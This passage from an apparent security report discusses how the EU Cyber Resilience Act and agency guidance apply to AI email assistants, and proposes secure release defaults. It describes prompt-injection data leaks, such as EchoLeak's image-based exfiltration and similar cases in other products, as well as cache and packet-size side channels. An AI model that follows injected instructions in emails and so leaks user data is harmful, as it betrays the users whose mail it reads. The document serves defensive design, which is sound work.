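The Act has no separate category for AI assistants, so coverage depends largely on how a company supplies them. The Act covers an email assistant that people install on a phone or computer. It also covers the maker's own online processing if the app needs it to perform any of its functions. It generally doesn't cover an assistant that people use only through a website, even one with the same model and the same leak.

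The Act requires covered products to have a secure default configuration and a way to restore it, unless the maker and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The maker must also protect the confidentiality of data, process only the data the product needs, and limit the product's attack surface, including external interfaces. These requirements depend on a risk assessment, and the Act doesn't mention image loading, caches or packet lengths. A maker who never considers packet sizes could therefore write an assessment that looks complete but omits padding.

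Under the timetable in the adopted Act, these duties apply from 11 December 2027. At the end of 2026, makers' main duty is to report problems, a requirement that took effect on 11 September. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability, or of a severe incident affecting its product's security, has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For a vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

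A researcher's demonstration doesn't count as active exploitation. Microsoft probably wouldn't have had to report EchoLeak as actively exploited, since it says the flaw affected no customers. At the end of 2026, the Act can require a company to report an attack that exploited an unsafe default, but it doesn't yet require companies to ship safe defaults.

### A first release of the email assistant

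Suppose a small company is about to release the email assistant from the earlier examples as a website and a phone app. The assistant reads the user's mailbox, sends the relevant messages to another company's model, and displays the answer as Markdown.

If the developers followed only RAND's baseline for external products, they would filter inputs, protect their credentials, put a firewall in front of their servers and watch for misuse. An email like the one in EchoLeak could still get past the filter and leak the claim number through an image. The image request would bypass the firewall because it goes straight from the user's browser to the attacker.

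NCSC's rule about sending output to external systems would prevent the leak if the developers realised that displaying an image sends output to one. They might not realise this, because the answer seems to go only to the user, so they also need a threat model that includes the browser.

A first release consistent with the guidance, and with what the earlier cases add to it, could have these settings:

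| Feature | Setting at release | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and HTML in answers | No images, and HTML appears as text | Nobody |
| Links | The assistant links to the original email on its own site and removes other addresses | An administrator, for one domain at a time |
| Streaming | A sanitiser checks every version before display | Nobody |
| Scripts and other page resources | Only from the assistant's own site, where outsiders can't store or relay data | Nobody |
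| Opening web pages | Off | The user, for one conversation and only for addresses she types |
| Sending email | Plain-text drafts, which the user checks and sends | Nobody |
| Slack, Telegram and similar apps | Not connected | The developers, after testing each app |
| Connections from the server | Only to the mail service and model provider, through approved accounts | The developers, in a new release |
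| Prompt cache | Separate for each user | Nobody |
| Requests and answers in transit | Padded to a few fixed sizes on every connection | Nobody |
| Logs | No message text, and access for few employees | Nobody |

"Nobody" means the product has no switch for the setting, which is what NCSC prefers. Leaving out switches also makes testing easier, because ten independent on-off switches would give 1,024 configurations to test.

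The link rule requires one extra click from the user. To get the insurer's form, she opens the original email and follows the link there. That address can't contain anything the model has just read, because the sender wrote it beforehand.

Opening web pages is the main remaining outbound channel when the user allows it. Suppose the user types one address, the attacker controls that page, and the software permits up to five fetches per conversation. An injected instruction can then influence only how often and when the assistant opens the page. The number of fetches has six possible values, from zero to five, so it carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The timing of the requests could carry more, which the software can limit by fetching the page once and reusing the stored text.

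The cache and padding settings have no clear counterpart in the AI guidance, and the company may depend on its model provider for both. If the provider can't separate caches within one account, the developers can put a secret random string in each user's prompt instead. NCSC recommends checking a provider's security before choosing it, and cache separation and padding are useful things to ask about.

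Before each release, the developers should put a fixed set of malicious emails into a test mailbox and record every request the server, browser and phone make. They should also compare packet sizes for answers of known length and test whether a second account gets faster replies when it submits the first account's text.

### Lost features and disabled protections

One objection to these settings is that they make a product less attractive, since it shows no charts or product photos and can't post a summary to Slack. The agencies ask makers to put protection ahead of appealing features that enlarge the attack surface. They accept that secure design may raise development costs, but expect makers to save on patches later. A small company that loses its customers to a more convenient rival may never see those savings. The agencies say customers should demand evidence of security before they buy,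 but most people choosing an email app won't ask about image proxies. A legal minimum for every maker is a better solution, though the European one doesn't apply yet and won't cover many assistants that run only on a website.

The loss also varies by product, because a shopping assistant needs pictures far more than an email assistant does. Both can be secure by default, since the agencies ask makers to model the threats to each product instead of prescribing one configuration.

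Users may also switch protections off, as the blogger DeepakNess did with Antigravity's sandbox. The agencies recommend repeated alerts, like a car's seat belt chime, but concede that these can cause alert fatigue. OpenAI raised the same concern about link warnings. A chime works because it signals one unusual state that the driver can quickly end, which isn't true of warnings about every unfamiliar link. It makes more sense to alert only administrators who have turned off a major protection, and to let permissions for individual sites expire automatically.

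The agencies also want makers to watch how customers use a product and to publish figures on permissions customers have granted but don't use. If most users turn off the same protection, the maker has probably designed it badly. Fixing the file-permission problem that made DeepakNess give up on the sandbox would have protected him better than another warning.

### Checklists and combinations of features

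Checklists can miss leaks that arise only when several features work together. The standard example is the lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, each of which might pass a review by itself. GitHub closed such a leak in Copilot Chat in 2024 by blocking images from untrusted domains. Willison (2024) listed five other products that had already had the same kind of leak.

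Checking every combination of features quickly becomes impractical, because a product with 12 features has 220 groups of three. Developers can instead record whether each feature exposes private data to the model, whether it brings in text from outsiders, and whether it can cause an outside request. That takes 36 answers for 12 features, and the product needs closer review once each question has at least one yes. Each new feature requires only three more answers.

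The method fails if someone answers a question wrongly. For example, Microsoft's developers would probably have said that a Teams preview service belonged to their own company and couldn't reach outsiders. A network test can catch such mistakes. Observed channels don't require injected text, so they need a separate question about what an outsider can time, count or measure.

Checklists still help developers catch ordinary omissions. RAND's longer list would remind a developer to check the output format, but the baseline list would not. Hodgson and colleagues don't present their guide as a replacement for compliance frameworks or expert advice.

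### Leaks that companies call known or intended

Google classed leaks in Antigravity as intended or known, and Anthropic, by PromptArmor's account, already knew of Claude's file-upload weakness when it released Cowork.

The NCSC lets a provider pass a risk on to users only if the provider can't mitigate it. The provider then has to explain the risk and how to use the product safely. Antigravity's warning to new users met part of this requirement, but a warning alone wasn't enough because Google could have reduced the risk by removing webhook.site from the default allowlist. Anthropic could also mitigate the upload weakness, and later did so by adding a check on session tokens.

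The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want makers to publish complete and accurate records of vulnerabilities, and warn against treating a high number of records as a sign of poor quality. After a compromise, they expect the maker to explain whether a setting would have prevented it, and to consider making that setting the default at no extra charge. Neither they nor NCSC sets a deadline for fixing a known flaw. NCSC asks only for action "quickly and appropriately", which gives companies wide discretion.

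The Cyber Resilience Act will be stricter for the products it covers. From December 2027, a maker may not put a product on the EU market with known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to its risk assessment. Under the Act, behaviour that a cyber threat can exploit is a vulnerability even if the maker intended it. If a company's website lists a data leak as a known issue, that listing would then be evidence against the company.
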